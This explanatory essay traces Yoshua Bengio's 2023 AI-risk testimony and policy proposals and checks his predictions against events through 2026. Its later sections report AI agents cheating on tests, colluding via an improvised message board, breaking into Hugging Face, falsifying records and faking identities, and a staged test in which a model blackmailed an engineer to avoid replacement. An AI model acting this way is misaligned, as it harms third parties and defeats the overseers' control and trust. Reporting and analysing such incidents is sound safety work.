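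Part of this dispute is about words, because Bengio never proposed a system with no objective. The one he described in 2023 had the objective of understanding the world and answering questions truthfully, with no plans to change anything. The substantive difference is who chooses the actions. In LeCun's design the machine chooses them to reach a goal, so its safety depends on people having specified the goal and the limits completely. In Bengio's design people choose them, so a mistake in the machine's training should do less damage, but someone can still write a program that turns the answers into actions. LeCun may be right that customers will get more use from a machine that acts. Bengio's design seems safer, at least until somebody shows how to specify the limits that LeCun's design needs.

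The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 did not change LeCun's mind. He told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about it and similar incidents, which he called "totally preventable". "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he described the sandboxes that should have contained them as "leaky and horribly designed". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, also blamed OpenAI's management.

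LeCun may well be right about the sandboxes, but his explanation is hard to reconcile with what he said before the Munk Debate. He told Griffiths then that engineers would test early systems in a sandbox and that dangerous machines would not appear "just because we are careless". Three years later he was blaming carelessness at one of the richest laboratories in the world. No one had asked the agents to attack another company. They broke in because it helped them score well on a test, which is how Bengio had said an instrumental goal would work. The incident also supports LeCun in one way, because the failure came while the damage was still limited and there was time to learn from it.

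At a press event in Seoul on 12 October, LeCun again called an AI takeover science fiction and opposed slowing development, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that AI would advance gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful system could appear suddenly, and that with proper safety standards developing it would be safer than building a jet. He added that developers could fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, a more relaxed view than in February, when he had posted that these models were intrinsically unsafe. Bengio was no less worried than before, and told CBS News in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that the race was still on.

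## The US Senate testimony and his policy proposals, July to December 2023

On 25 July 2023, a month after the debate in Toronto, Bengio testified before the US Senate's Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, with Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to the official record, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the subcommittee's leaders already wanted legislation. Four days before the hearing, seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, which the chairman, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, called "unspecific and unenforceable". He had concluded that the country needed a new agency. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, feared that a few corporations would control AI and become governments unto themselves.

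The senators asked Bengio how to regulate AI and hardly questioned why he wanted it regulated. None of the three witnesses held LeCun's view. But the senators did not support everything Bengio had called for that year. Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen."

### The senators' questions

Blumenthal began with the 2024 election. Amodei recommended watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-generated material, and a law requiring visible labels. Bengio agreed but warned that some people would ignore such a law. Several companies had published their models' weights, the connection strengths that a network learns in training. The original training might cost a hundred million dollars, but anyone could retrain the model very cheaply to behave like an internet troll. "I don't know how to fix this," he said. When Blumenthal asked for solutions, Bengio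 suggested that governments stop the release of more large models, since very few companies could make them.

He also wanted social media companies to accept only users who had proved their identity, ideally in person. He compared this to banking rules and thought the companies would welcome a requirement that applied to all of them. He did not say what would happen to dissidents and others with good reasons to stay anonymous. When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked about faked voices and images, he said the penalties for counterfeiting people should be at least as high as those for counterfeiting money.

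Blumenthal then asked whether people could develop countermeasures against superhuman AI. Bengio said that the right regulation might reduce the probability of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100", but did not explain the figure. That would reduce the 8.7% risk in the earlier worked example to about one in 1,150. Bengio thought regulation alone was not enough, partly because bad actors would not follow the rules, so he also wanted research on defences.

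Near the end of the hearing, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do immediately. Russell wanted an agency and the power to remove from the market any system that broke certain rules. Amodei wanted a system of tests and audits by 2025 or 2026, because he expected that within two or three years AI would be able to help many more people carry out large biological attacks. Bengio supported Russell's requests and added that society should spend as much on making AI safe as on making it more capable. Russell had estimated that about $10 billion a month was going into start-ups working on human-level AI, so Bengio was asking for about $120 billion a year.

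Bengio wanted a single agency because Congress could not foresee every rule that AI would need in two or three years, whereas an agency could keep writing new ones. He also said the United States would need "a single voice" when it negotiated with other countries.

### An incomplete contract

In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), the longer document he submitted for the hearing, Bengio distinguished an AI system's goals from its ability to achieve them. He compared this to a contract in which Company A hires Company B to do a job. The contract states what A wants, and B's competence determines how well B can deliver it. A could hire a highly competent B to do something terrible, and a person can likewise give a capable AI a malicious goal just by changing its instructions.

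The analogy also explains how harm can occur without malice. A cannot anticipate every circumstance, so the contract always has gaps, and B can follow its wording while defeating its purpose. Economists call this an incomplete contract, and Bengio noted that work on such problems had won the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics. He expected lawmakers to recognise the problem because they had all seen companies obey the letter of a law while subverting its spirit.

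Most commercial contracts work tolerably well despite their gaps, because courts interpret them, B usually wants A's business again, and the two companies can rewrite the contract when a loophole causes trouble. Bengio answered only the last of these points, arguing that people tend to close loopholes after somebody has exploited them, and that with superhuman AI "we may only have a few chances". The analogy is a good explanation of why alignment is hard, but it is little help in judging how bad a failure would be.

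Bengio described three scenarios that worried him. In one, a person deliberately uses AI as a weapon, for example to design a computer virus or spread disinformation. In another, an AI tool does harm that its operator did not intend. A bank's software might discriminate against people of colour because its training data were biased, or officers in a nuclear crisis might trust a computer's faulty recommendation. The third was loss of control. He acknowledged that this might sound like science fiction, but told the senators it was "sound and real computer science".

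### One virus and four factors

Bengio then listed four conditions for major harm, each of which governments could influence: access, misalignment, raw intellectual power and scope of actions. His testimony includes most of the details needed to show how all four apply to one threat, an engineered virus.

Access comes first, because an attacker needs a capable model. Bengio compared access to such models with permission to pilot passenger jets, which very few people receive, and only after others have checked their skill and trustworthiness. Governments could similarly license the people who work with powerful AI and monitor what they ask it to do.

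If the attacker gets access, the outcome depends on alignment. Bengio wanted AI to act as its operators intend and in agreement with society's values. An attacker's intentions conflict with those values, so the model has to refuse its operator. Bengio proposed independent audits to test how well a system was aligned, and asked who should decide which values it must follow, but did not answer that question.

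The model must also know enough biology to be useful. This is a matter of intellectual power, which depends on the algorithms, computing power and data. Governments could monitor all three and restrict the most sensitive data. Amodei testified that the models of 2023 could already supply some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, though "incompletely and unreliably".

If a model can only write text, an attacker still has to do the laboratory work. A model that could also act online could order DNA and hire people who did not know what they were helping to assemble. Bengio wanted limits on how the most capable systems could use the internet. He also wanted governments to monitor and restrict how biotechnology companies create modified organisms, which would help even against an attacker without AI.

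Since a successful attack needs all four conditions, governments don't have to control any of them perfectly. If the controls on each condition stopped nine attempts in ten and failed independently, only one attempt in 10,000 would succeed. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Bengio preferred several moderate precautions to a single strict one.

Publishing a model's weights removes much of this protection, because several barriers fail at once. Anyone can download the model, retrain it to stop refusing, and connect it to whatever tools they like. The only remaining barriers are the limits of the model's ability and outside defences, such as checks by companies that sell DNA. In December he told the Senate that researchers had removed the safety protections from Meta's Llama 2 with little effort and a few hundred dollars.

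### What he asked for

Bengio made three main requests. The first was for national and international regulation that subjected AI to more scrutiny than medicines, transport or nuclear power receive. The second was for much more research on safety and governance, most of it published openly. The third was for secure laboratories in several countries to develop countermeasures against rogue AI.

Bengio listed his most demanding proposals near the end of the testimony. Companies and people with access to highly capable systems would need licences. Developers would have to register any advanced system trained with more than a specified amount of computing power. Only licensed organisations could have the source code and weights of models beyond a certain level of competence. Bengio also proposed strict rules or bans on building highly advanced AI with methods that might give it unintended goals,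 until there was "clear evidence" that such systems were safe.

Bengio gave reinforcement learning as his example of such a method. OpenAI had already used it to train ChatGPT, so a strict version of the ban would have stopped companies from using it to build much more capable chatbots. Bengio did not specify how advanced a system had to be before the ban applied.

Licences could also concentrate power, a risk Bengio had warned about for years. If only a few companies may hold the strongest models, the law protects their position. He proposed requiring a substantial fraction of the licensed organisations to spread the benefits, through public funding or a duty to serve the global public good. This would do more to share the benefits of AI than to share control of it.

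Enforcement is difficult too. Regulators can measure computing power, but it is an imperfect guide to danger, since a small model trained on specialised biological data may be more dangerous than a large chatbot. Developers also need less computing power to reach the same ability as algorithms improve. Bengio wanted regulators to track training data as well, and he later wrote that any threshold would have to change over time. He proposed using trade barriers to pressure countries that refused to cooperate, but this would work only while the cooperating countries control something the others need, such as the best chips.

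The harm to open research is harder to avoid. Scientists outside the companies often study a model by examining and altering its weights, which they could not do without a licence. Bengio told the senators that he had been "a staunch advocate of open source" for his whole career and that only a tiny minority of open code could be dangerous. Yet he wanted university ethics boards to review AI research, because a wealthy criminal could use a university's published code to train a system that the university could never afford. These boards would have to guess what strangers might do with an idea, which is much harder than judging the risk to patients in a particular trial, as medical ethics boards do.

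Bengio thought rules in one country would not be enough, so he also asked for a worldwide treaty and a UN agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nine days after the hearing, he wrote in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023), submitted to the US National AI Advisory Committee, that the "immediate and primary action" should be talks with China. He thought other countries would join more easily once the US and China had agreed on principles, including a promise not to use powerful AI to attack each other or destabilise each other's government and economy. Poorer countries would get a share of AI's benefits in return for signing.

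### The network of laboratories

Bengio devoted most of *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, his essay in the October 2023 issue of the Journal of Democracy, to laboratories that would build AI to defend people against a rogue AI. He argued that humanity needed this "Plan B" because regulation would be imperfect or late, some countries would have weak rules, and criminals would break them. The laboratories would keep much of their work secret so that attackers could not learn how to get around the defensive AI.

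He wanted a network of laboratories in several democracies, coordinated by one umbrella organisation. He argued that if a single country had the best AI and its democracy collapsed, nobody could resist that country. If one laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI, the others would have systems of similar strength. The teams would also try different ideas and share their results. At the hearing, he had suggested starting with the G7 or the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

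The laboratories would be non-profit and independent of governments, although governments would provide most of the money. Bengio thought investors would push a company to win market share and keep its discoveries to itself, while a government might use the technology against foreign rivals or domestic opponents. The laboratories' rules would forbid them from seeking military or economic dominance. The laboratories would share any safe by-products, such as medical applications, with other researchers and industry.

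In the essay, Bengio stated the problem of concentrated power more plainly than he had in July, admitting that licensing and limits on open models could harm democracy by giving "dangerously excessive power" to whoever ran the few permitted laboratories. He relied on the laboratories' mission and governance to prevent this. To support his earlier view that dictatorships would handle AI badly, he compared a dictator to a machine learning system that settles on a single explanation of the data, and a democracy to one that weighs all the plausible explanations.

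The plan has serious difficulties. Bengio wrote that nobody yet knew how to build AI guaranteed to be safe, but the laboratories would have to build very powerful AI before they could defend anyone with it. If they shared their methods, their defensive systems might share a hidden flaw, and several could fail at once. Bengio hoped that the defenders would stay ahead because a rogue AI would probably be based on published research. That would not be true of one that escaped from a leading company, since those companies keep their best methods secret. Russell had also told the senators that no government agency could match the money going into such companies.

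The argument for a network over a single laboratory is much stronger because it does not depend on a forecast about rogue AI. One government or company might abuse a powerful system even if the system is perfectly obedient.

### The "doomsday" forum

On 6 December Bengio returned to the Senate for a private meeting on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", the eighth of nine "AI Insight Forums" organised by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Schumer began by giving each of the 17 participants up to thirty seconds to state a probability of doom and a probability of hope, according to Miller (2023) in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*. Russell, another participant, said afterwards that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI.

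Bengio's position had become stricter since July. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he proposed that anyone planning to build potentially catastrophic AI should have to demonstrate that it would be safe "prior to full training and deployment". He compared this to the rule for new drugs, which requires the manufacturer to prove safety rather than the government to prove danger. He thought this requirement would give companies a strong reason to pay for safety research.

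Drug companies can test a new medicine on a small group of people, but Bengio wanted evidence about an AI system before its developers had finished training it. In July he had testified that no advanced system was demonstrably safe against loss of control. If regulators had applied his rule literally, they might have stopped development of the most powerful models until researchers found a way to prove safety, which could have taken far longer than the six months proposed in the pause letter. But unlike the letter, his proposal gave companies a condition they could try to meet.

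He also wanted regulators to have a secure off-switch to use if a system proved unsafe. A regulator would probably depend on the AI less than its users do, and so be more willing to turn it off. The switch would not stop copies that had escaped to other computers, and Bengio presented it as only one of several layers of defence. He added that a regulator, "and not the CEO of a company", should decide whether to publish the weights of a powerful model.

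Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, was more sceptical. In her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, she urged lawmakers to stay clear-eyed about "grandiose, uncertain claims", since people had often said that new technologies were beyond human control. She told Tech Policy Press that she put doom from AI in the same range as other hypothetical, unproven risks. Bengio conceded part of this in his own statement, writing that anyone could be only so confident about dangers that nobody had reproduced in a laboratory, but he still favoured precaution.

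Schumer accepted some of Bengio's case. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), he called for enforceable guardrails and said the federal government had a role in alignment research. But he thought competition in the open-source community could make AI safer if the leading developers were more open, which is nearly the opposite of what Bengio had recommended for the most capable models. In its roadmap after the forums, the Senate AI Working Group reported "broad bipartisan interest in AI" and left the drafting of bills to committees.

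### The international report

On 2 November 2023, at the end of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, the British government announced that Bengio would chair a report on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks of Frontier AI* (2023) limits the report to summarising existing research, without recommending policies. Representatives of the countries at the summit, including the United States and China, would advise him.

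As chair, Bengio could not use the report to promote licences or the network of laboratories. These limits made it easier for governments that disagreed about regulation to support the work, and gave some protection against the complaint that Britain had put a campaigner in charge. The report has since become a regular publication. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the first full edition, drew on the work of 100 experts. That October, the organisers began publishing shorter updates because the field was moving too fast for one report a year, according to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) devoted the second update, in November, to technical safeguards and risk management.

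The next full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), had an advisory panel with representatives of 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. When it came out, Bengio told Transformer that AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks. This judgement concerned policy as well as science, and he made it in an interview because the report contains no specific recommendations.

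### What has become law

By late 2026, governments had adopted several of Bengio's proposals about disclosure and testing, but almost none that would require a developer to get permission or give up control.

| What Bengio proposed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Registration of models above a computing threshold | The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 order required similar reports in the US, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. |
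| Safety evaluations and incident reports | The EU requires both for the largest models. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. |
| Labels on AI-generated content | China and South Korea require them. |
| Licences for developers, with the burden of proof on them | Neither the EU nor the US has a general licensing system for powerful models. |
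| A regulator's off-switch | No major regulator has one, though the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market. |
| A regulator's decision on whether to publish weights | Companies generally still decide for themselves. |
| Bans on risky training methods such as reinforcement learning | No major jurisdiction has adopted one. |
| A multilateral network of defensive laboratories | Governments have not built it. Several have set up institutes that test models, and Bengio's own non-profit, LawZero, does research on safer designs. |
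| A worldwide safety treaty and inspection agency | Neither exists. |

The EU has gone furthest towards the system Bengio described, though its law lets a company release a large model without first proving it safe. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which Bengio had cited in his testimony as an example of flexible regulation, died in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes that only a few jurisdictions have begun to formally require risk management.

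The US government has sometimes gone further in practice than in law. In 2026 it asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed its capabilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). It had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two models because they could carry out cyberattacks. This is close to Bengio's idea that governments should be able to hold back a dangerous system, but he had asked for clear, mandatory standards and independent audits. In the summer of 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced AI but decided not to publish it (Hiscott et al., 2026, *AISN #79*), so outsiders cannot judge whether the tests are strict or whether officials apply them equally to every company.

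International agreement has advanced mainly on the science. The UN now has its own expert panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has issued its first report, the *Preliminary Report*. Early in 2026 Bengio did not expect treaties from that February's summit in India, though he thought informal coordination could still help. On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" and that companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but had "no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

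## The 2023 predictions compared with events up to December 2026

By the time Bengio addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026, AI agents had done some of what he warned about in 2023. His writings from that year contain at least six claims that later events have tested in some way.

| What Bengio predicted in 2023 | Where he wrote it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning might improve radically within a few years | FAQ, June | Confirmed, though mostly by a different method from his own |
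| Developers could easily turn chatbots into agents | May essay | Confirmed, but it took much more than a simple program |
| Agents might pursue goals nobody gave them, including avoiding shutdown | Senate forum statement, December | Confirmed for unrequested goals; mainly staged tests for shutdown |
| AI would make cyberattacks and biological attacks easier | Senate testimony, July | Strong evidence for cyberattacks, weaker for biology |
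| AI would threaten democracy by manipulating opinion | Comments to the US advisory committee, August | AI can persuade people, but covert campaigns have had little effect |
| Competition would erode caution | FAQ, June | Mixed |

Most of these claims are about what could happen, so one good example is enough to confirm them, but showing that Bengio was right about the scale takes more evidence.

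### Reasoning

In July 2023 Bengio told the Senate that researchers "could be close to a breakthrough" on reasoning. Fourteen months later, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. Reasoning models write a private chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which strengthens the kinds of thinking that lead to correct answers.

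AI has progressed very quickly since 2023. When Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of hard questions from many disciplines, in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, appeared the same month. These results make it hard to argue that such systems only appear to reason.

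One part of Bengio's forecast has lagged. In the FAQ, he listed estimating one's own uncertainty among the system 2 skills that researchers were working on. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (November 2026) found in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In the firm's October tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so on 4%, so not all large models have this fault.

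Bengio was also only partly right about how the breakthrough would come. His laboratory had been working on a separate world model and GFlowNets, but what happened was closer to the working hypothesis in the FAQ, that researchers would keep existing networks and add new training for reasoning. That training was reinforcement learning, which he had wanted the Senate to restrict.

### From chatbots to agents

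Bengio was clearly right that companies would build agents, which they now sell as ordinary products. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was introduced. A year later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

But Bengio underestimated the work needed to build useful agents. In the August essay, he wrote that people could "cheaply transform a dialogue system into a goal-directed agent", citing Auto-GPT as an example. Useful agents came only after developers had spent heavily on training models to use software tools and finish long jobs. His warning still mostly holds for finished models, because anyone who can get a well-trained model can now turn it into an agent cheaply.

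Even the best agents still fail often. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours unaided in October, up from 23% in March.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence on AI goals that nobody set comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart from one another and mostly off the internet.

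Two investigators from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 records of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate on an improvised message board. They divided up the work of cheating on a test, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

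Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. Many agents had already cheated to get their answers, but believed the automatic scorer would also check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

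No human had ordered the attack, and some of the agents noted in their reasoning that it was probably outside their task. The incident fits the May essay's account of instrumental goals. It also matches a more specific prediction from December 2023, when Bengio listed "forming coalitions with humans and other AIs" among the strategies a misaligned system might use, a possibility few people were discussing at the time.

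The incident is weaker evidence for his prediction of deception. At least 96 of the agents' records contained falsified entries, all apparently small tests. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They were mostly trying to fool scoring software, which is still a serious fault because companies also rely on software to supervise their agents.

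The three researchers who carried out the investigation had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that they considered often unreliable, and they could not run the main model themselves. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents they were studying would have done something worse in other circumstances.

There were at least two similar incidents. In August, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reported that agents running on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) adds that those agents created fake human identities to manipulate people. It also describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki to collaborate on their tasks and imitated its administrator's name.

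Moody thinks the word "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues. His objection has some force against newspaper headlines, but much less against Bengio's definition, which concerns harm, not motives. These agents confirmed Bengio's account of the mechanism on a small scale, but they came nowhere near harming a large fraction of humanity.

### Avoiding shutdown

Bengio had told the Senate that a system might conclude it "must not be turned off" if it was to reach its goal. The best-known evidence comes from a simulation he described in a podcast early in 2026 (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). Researchers planted files about a model's upcoming replacement by a new version, along with fake emails showing that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair. Lynch and colleagues (2025), who ran the experiment at Anthropic,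 report in *Agentic Misalignment* that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96% of runs.

The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to protect its position, so the 96% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use. Training can also change the result. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour in one set of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. But a good result on a known test is only limited evidence of how the models would behave in situations nobody has thought to test.

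The behavior of the July 2026 agents is some evidence against a general drive for self-preservation. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs, because the results would help the others. "Recruiter" agents looked for volunteers who had little of their budget left and sometimes put considerable pressure on them. An agent that valued its own continuation above all else would have refused. The behavior is consistent with Bengio's prediction, since he expected self-preservation to emerge only where it served some other goal. But real incidents so far provide little support for the most frightening version, in which survival becomes the main goal.

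### Bengio's explanation of September 2026

On 11 September, two weeks after the reports on the break-in came out, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* set out some hypotheses about the causes. He wrote that he described systems as "seeking" something in the same way that people say a plant seeks sunlight. His argument concerned only how developers train these systems and what the systems then do.

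Developers first train a model to imitate human writing. People write to pursue their own goals, including staying alive and controlling their circumstances, and the model learns those patterns. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it to reason, act in the world and behave in ways human raters approve of. Bengio argued that a system trained this way will keep acting as if rewards were still coming. Larger models trained for longer are better at searching for actions that achieve their goals, so he expected the misbehaviour to worsen as models improve, unless developers change how they train them.

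He used these two causes to explain several faults. Chatbots flatter people because raters often prefer text that agrees with them. A system may resist replacement because it imitates people, because staying in operation helps with almost any task, or both. Agents cooperate because those with overlapping goals do better by sharing what they know.

OpenAI found evidence for the part about reinforcement learning. Its researchers reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model behind most of the attack. They found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common as training went on, and that training had reinforced some of the cheating.

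The cooperation is harder to explain as the rational pursuit of reward, which would give an agent reason to exchange information that helps both sides, but not to give up its own score for strangers. Some of the volunteers had little to lose, because they thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Still, Wijk and colleagues also saw a general inclination to help "peers". OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training other agents to work in teams. If so, Bengio's rational goal-seeker is too simple a model, and developers may be able to prevent some of this behaviour without giving up reinforcement learning.

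### Cyberattacks and biology

Bengio gave his most precise timeline in August 2023, when he told an American advisory committee that misuse of AI would directly threaten democracy and national security within one to three years, a period that ended in August 2026.

Bengio was roughly right about cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on simulated company networks, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break into the institute's small, weakly defended one. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reports that by December both of these OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network in every completed run, an attack that once needed a skilled team. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute had turned the safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access.

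The catastrophe that some people expected from this ability has not happened. In October 2026, researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, the language behind an estimated 70% of websites. News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Defenders had found the flaws first, with the same kind of tool that attackers would have used, which gives some support to the people who told Bengio in 2023 that defenders would have AI too.

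There is less evidence on biology, and it is mixed. In *Virology Capabilities Test*, Götting and colleagues (2025) gave expert virologists practical questions chosen to suit their specialities. The experts averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Answering questions correctly does not guarantee the ability to do laboratory work, which Hong and colleagues (2026) tested in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 beginners to carry out laboratory tasks with or without a language model, and all could use the internet. Of those with a model, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

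So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the models of mid-2025 were far weaker than today's. Anthropic still considers the danger serious enough to put strong biology safeguards on Fable 5.2, and organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity have to apply for the Mythos version of the same model. Bengio was right that AI would make expert knowledge of biology easier to get. Nobody knows whether this has made a biological attack much easier, because testing it directly would be unethical.

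### Persuasion

In April 2023, Bengio feared that people would use chatbots to manipulate public opinion. Two experiments from 2026 give very different impressions of how well that works.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) describes a test on 3,160 people of a chatbot that covertly argued against a user's opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

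This counts somewhat against the idea that a company or government could quietly change a population's views through the assistant everyone uses. A policy may come up only occasionally in eight weeks of ordinary chat, whereas an open debate presents every argument at once. But people can leave an open debate, and outside an experiment many would never start one. A one-point shift could also matter in a close vote if a chatbot applied the same pressure to all of its hundreds of millions of users.

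Real influence campaigns have been less impressive than the laboratory results. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* describes an attempt to stir up hostility to American data centres with cartoons, slogans and a rumour of a data leak that never happened. OpenAI put the campaign in the lowest category of a scale for such operations and judged that it had achieved practically nothing. A Russian operation did somewhat better. Some of its false claims spread far enough to draw official denials, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (October 2026). OpenAI can count only the campaigns it detects, and the most effective ones may be harder to detect.

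Bengio overstated the near-term threat to democracy from disinformation, or at least expected it too soon. He was more accurate in the FAQ, where he worried about a machine that uses conversation to form "a manipulative emotional connection" with a person. He now puts more weight on that danger. In September he told AFP, in an interview that The Korea Times published, that agents may form individual connections with people and persuade them to act in ways that "are not necessarily good for all of us".

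### Competition and caution

In the FAQ, Bengio gave competition between companies as an example of everyone pursuing their own interest at the expense of safety. OpenAI's conduct before the break-in seems to fit. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One OpenAI team had noticed some of the agents' messages and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know what this meant, and the tests resumed.

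This shows carelessness, but it doesn't show that competition caused it. Large organisations lose track of warnings even without rivals. OpenAI also had a legitimate reason to reduce the safeguards, since a test with all of them on would have shown less about what the models could do. The pace of releases is better evidence of a race. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, which was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis.

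Companies have also taken precautions that Bengio's argument gave little reason to expect. OpenAI quarantined the model behind most of the attack, delayed some of its training and gave outside investigators more than a thousand unedited records. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some training later in the year, and both have begun working with Google on a body to set common standards. The AI Futures Project (December 2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The companies still act on safety despite competition, but competition has limited how much they sacrifice for it.

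Bengio also predicted that people might lose control "by gradually handing it over", as organisations let AI make more decisions to keep up with rivals. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. At Google, however, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

### The 5-to-20-year range

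Bengio's predicted range for human-level AI, 2028 to 2043, has not yet begun. Many forecasters now expect human-level AI at the very start of that range or earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Bengio's August 2023 estimate implied a roughly 5% chance that human-level AI, an easier target, would arrive by mid-2028. Sentinel, another forecasting group, has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *'I was seriously wrong'* (Nextgov/FCW, November 2026).

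These forecasts depend largely on AI speeding up AI research, and the laboratories disagree about how much it has done so. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. In October, Google DeepMind reported that its own progress had not accelerated significantly. Sceptics were slow to notice the rapid progress of earlier years, but forecasters can also read too much into one good year.

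Bengio has become more guarded about dates. In the podcast interview, recorded in January, he called himself "fairly agnostic about timelines" and referred to METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete. He put the length at about half an hour, doubling every seven months, and said that if this continued, AI would plan at a human level in about five years. At that rate, the length would reach about an hour and a half by December 2026 and about 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks, after five years. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so he had either started from a cautious figure or underestimated the speed of progress again.

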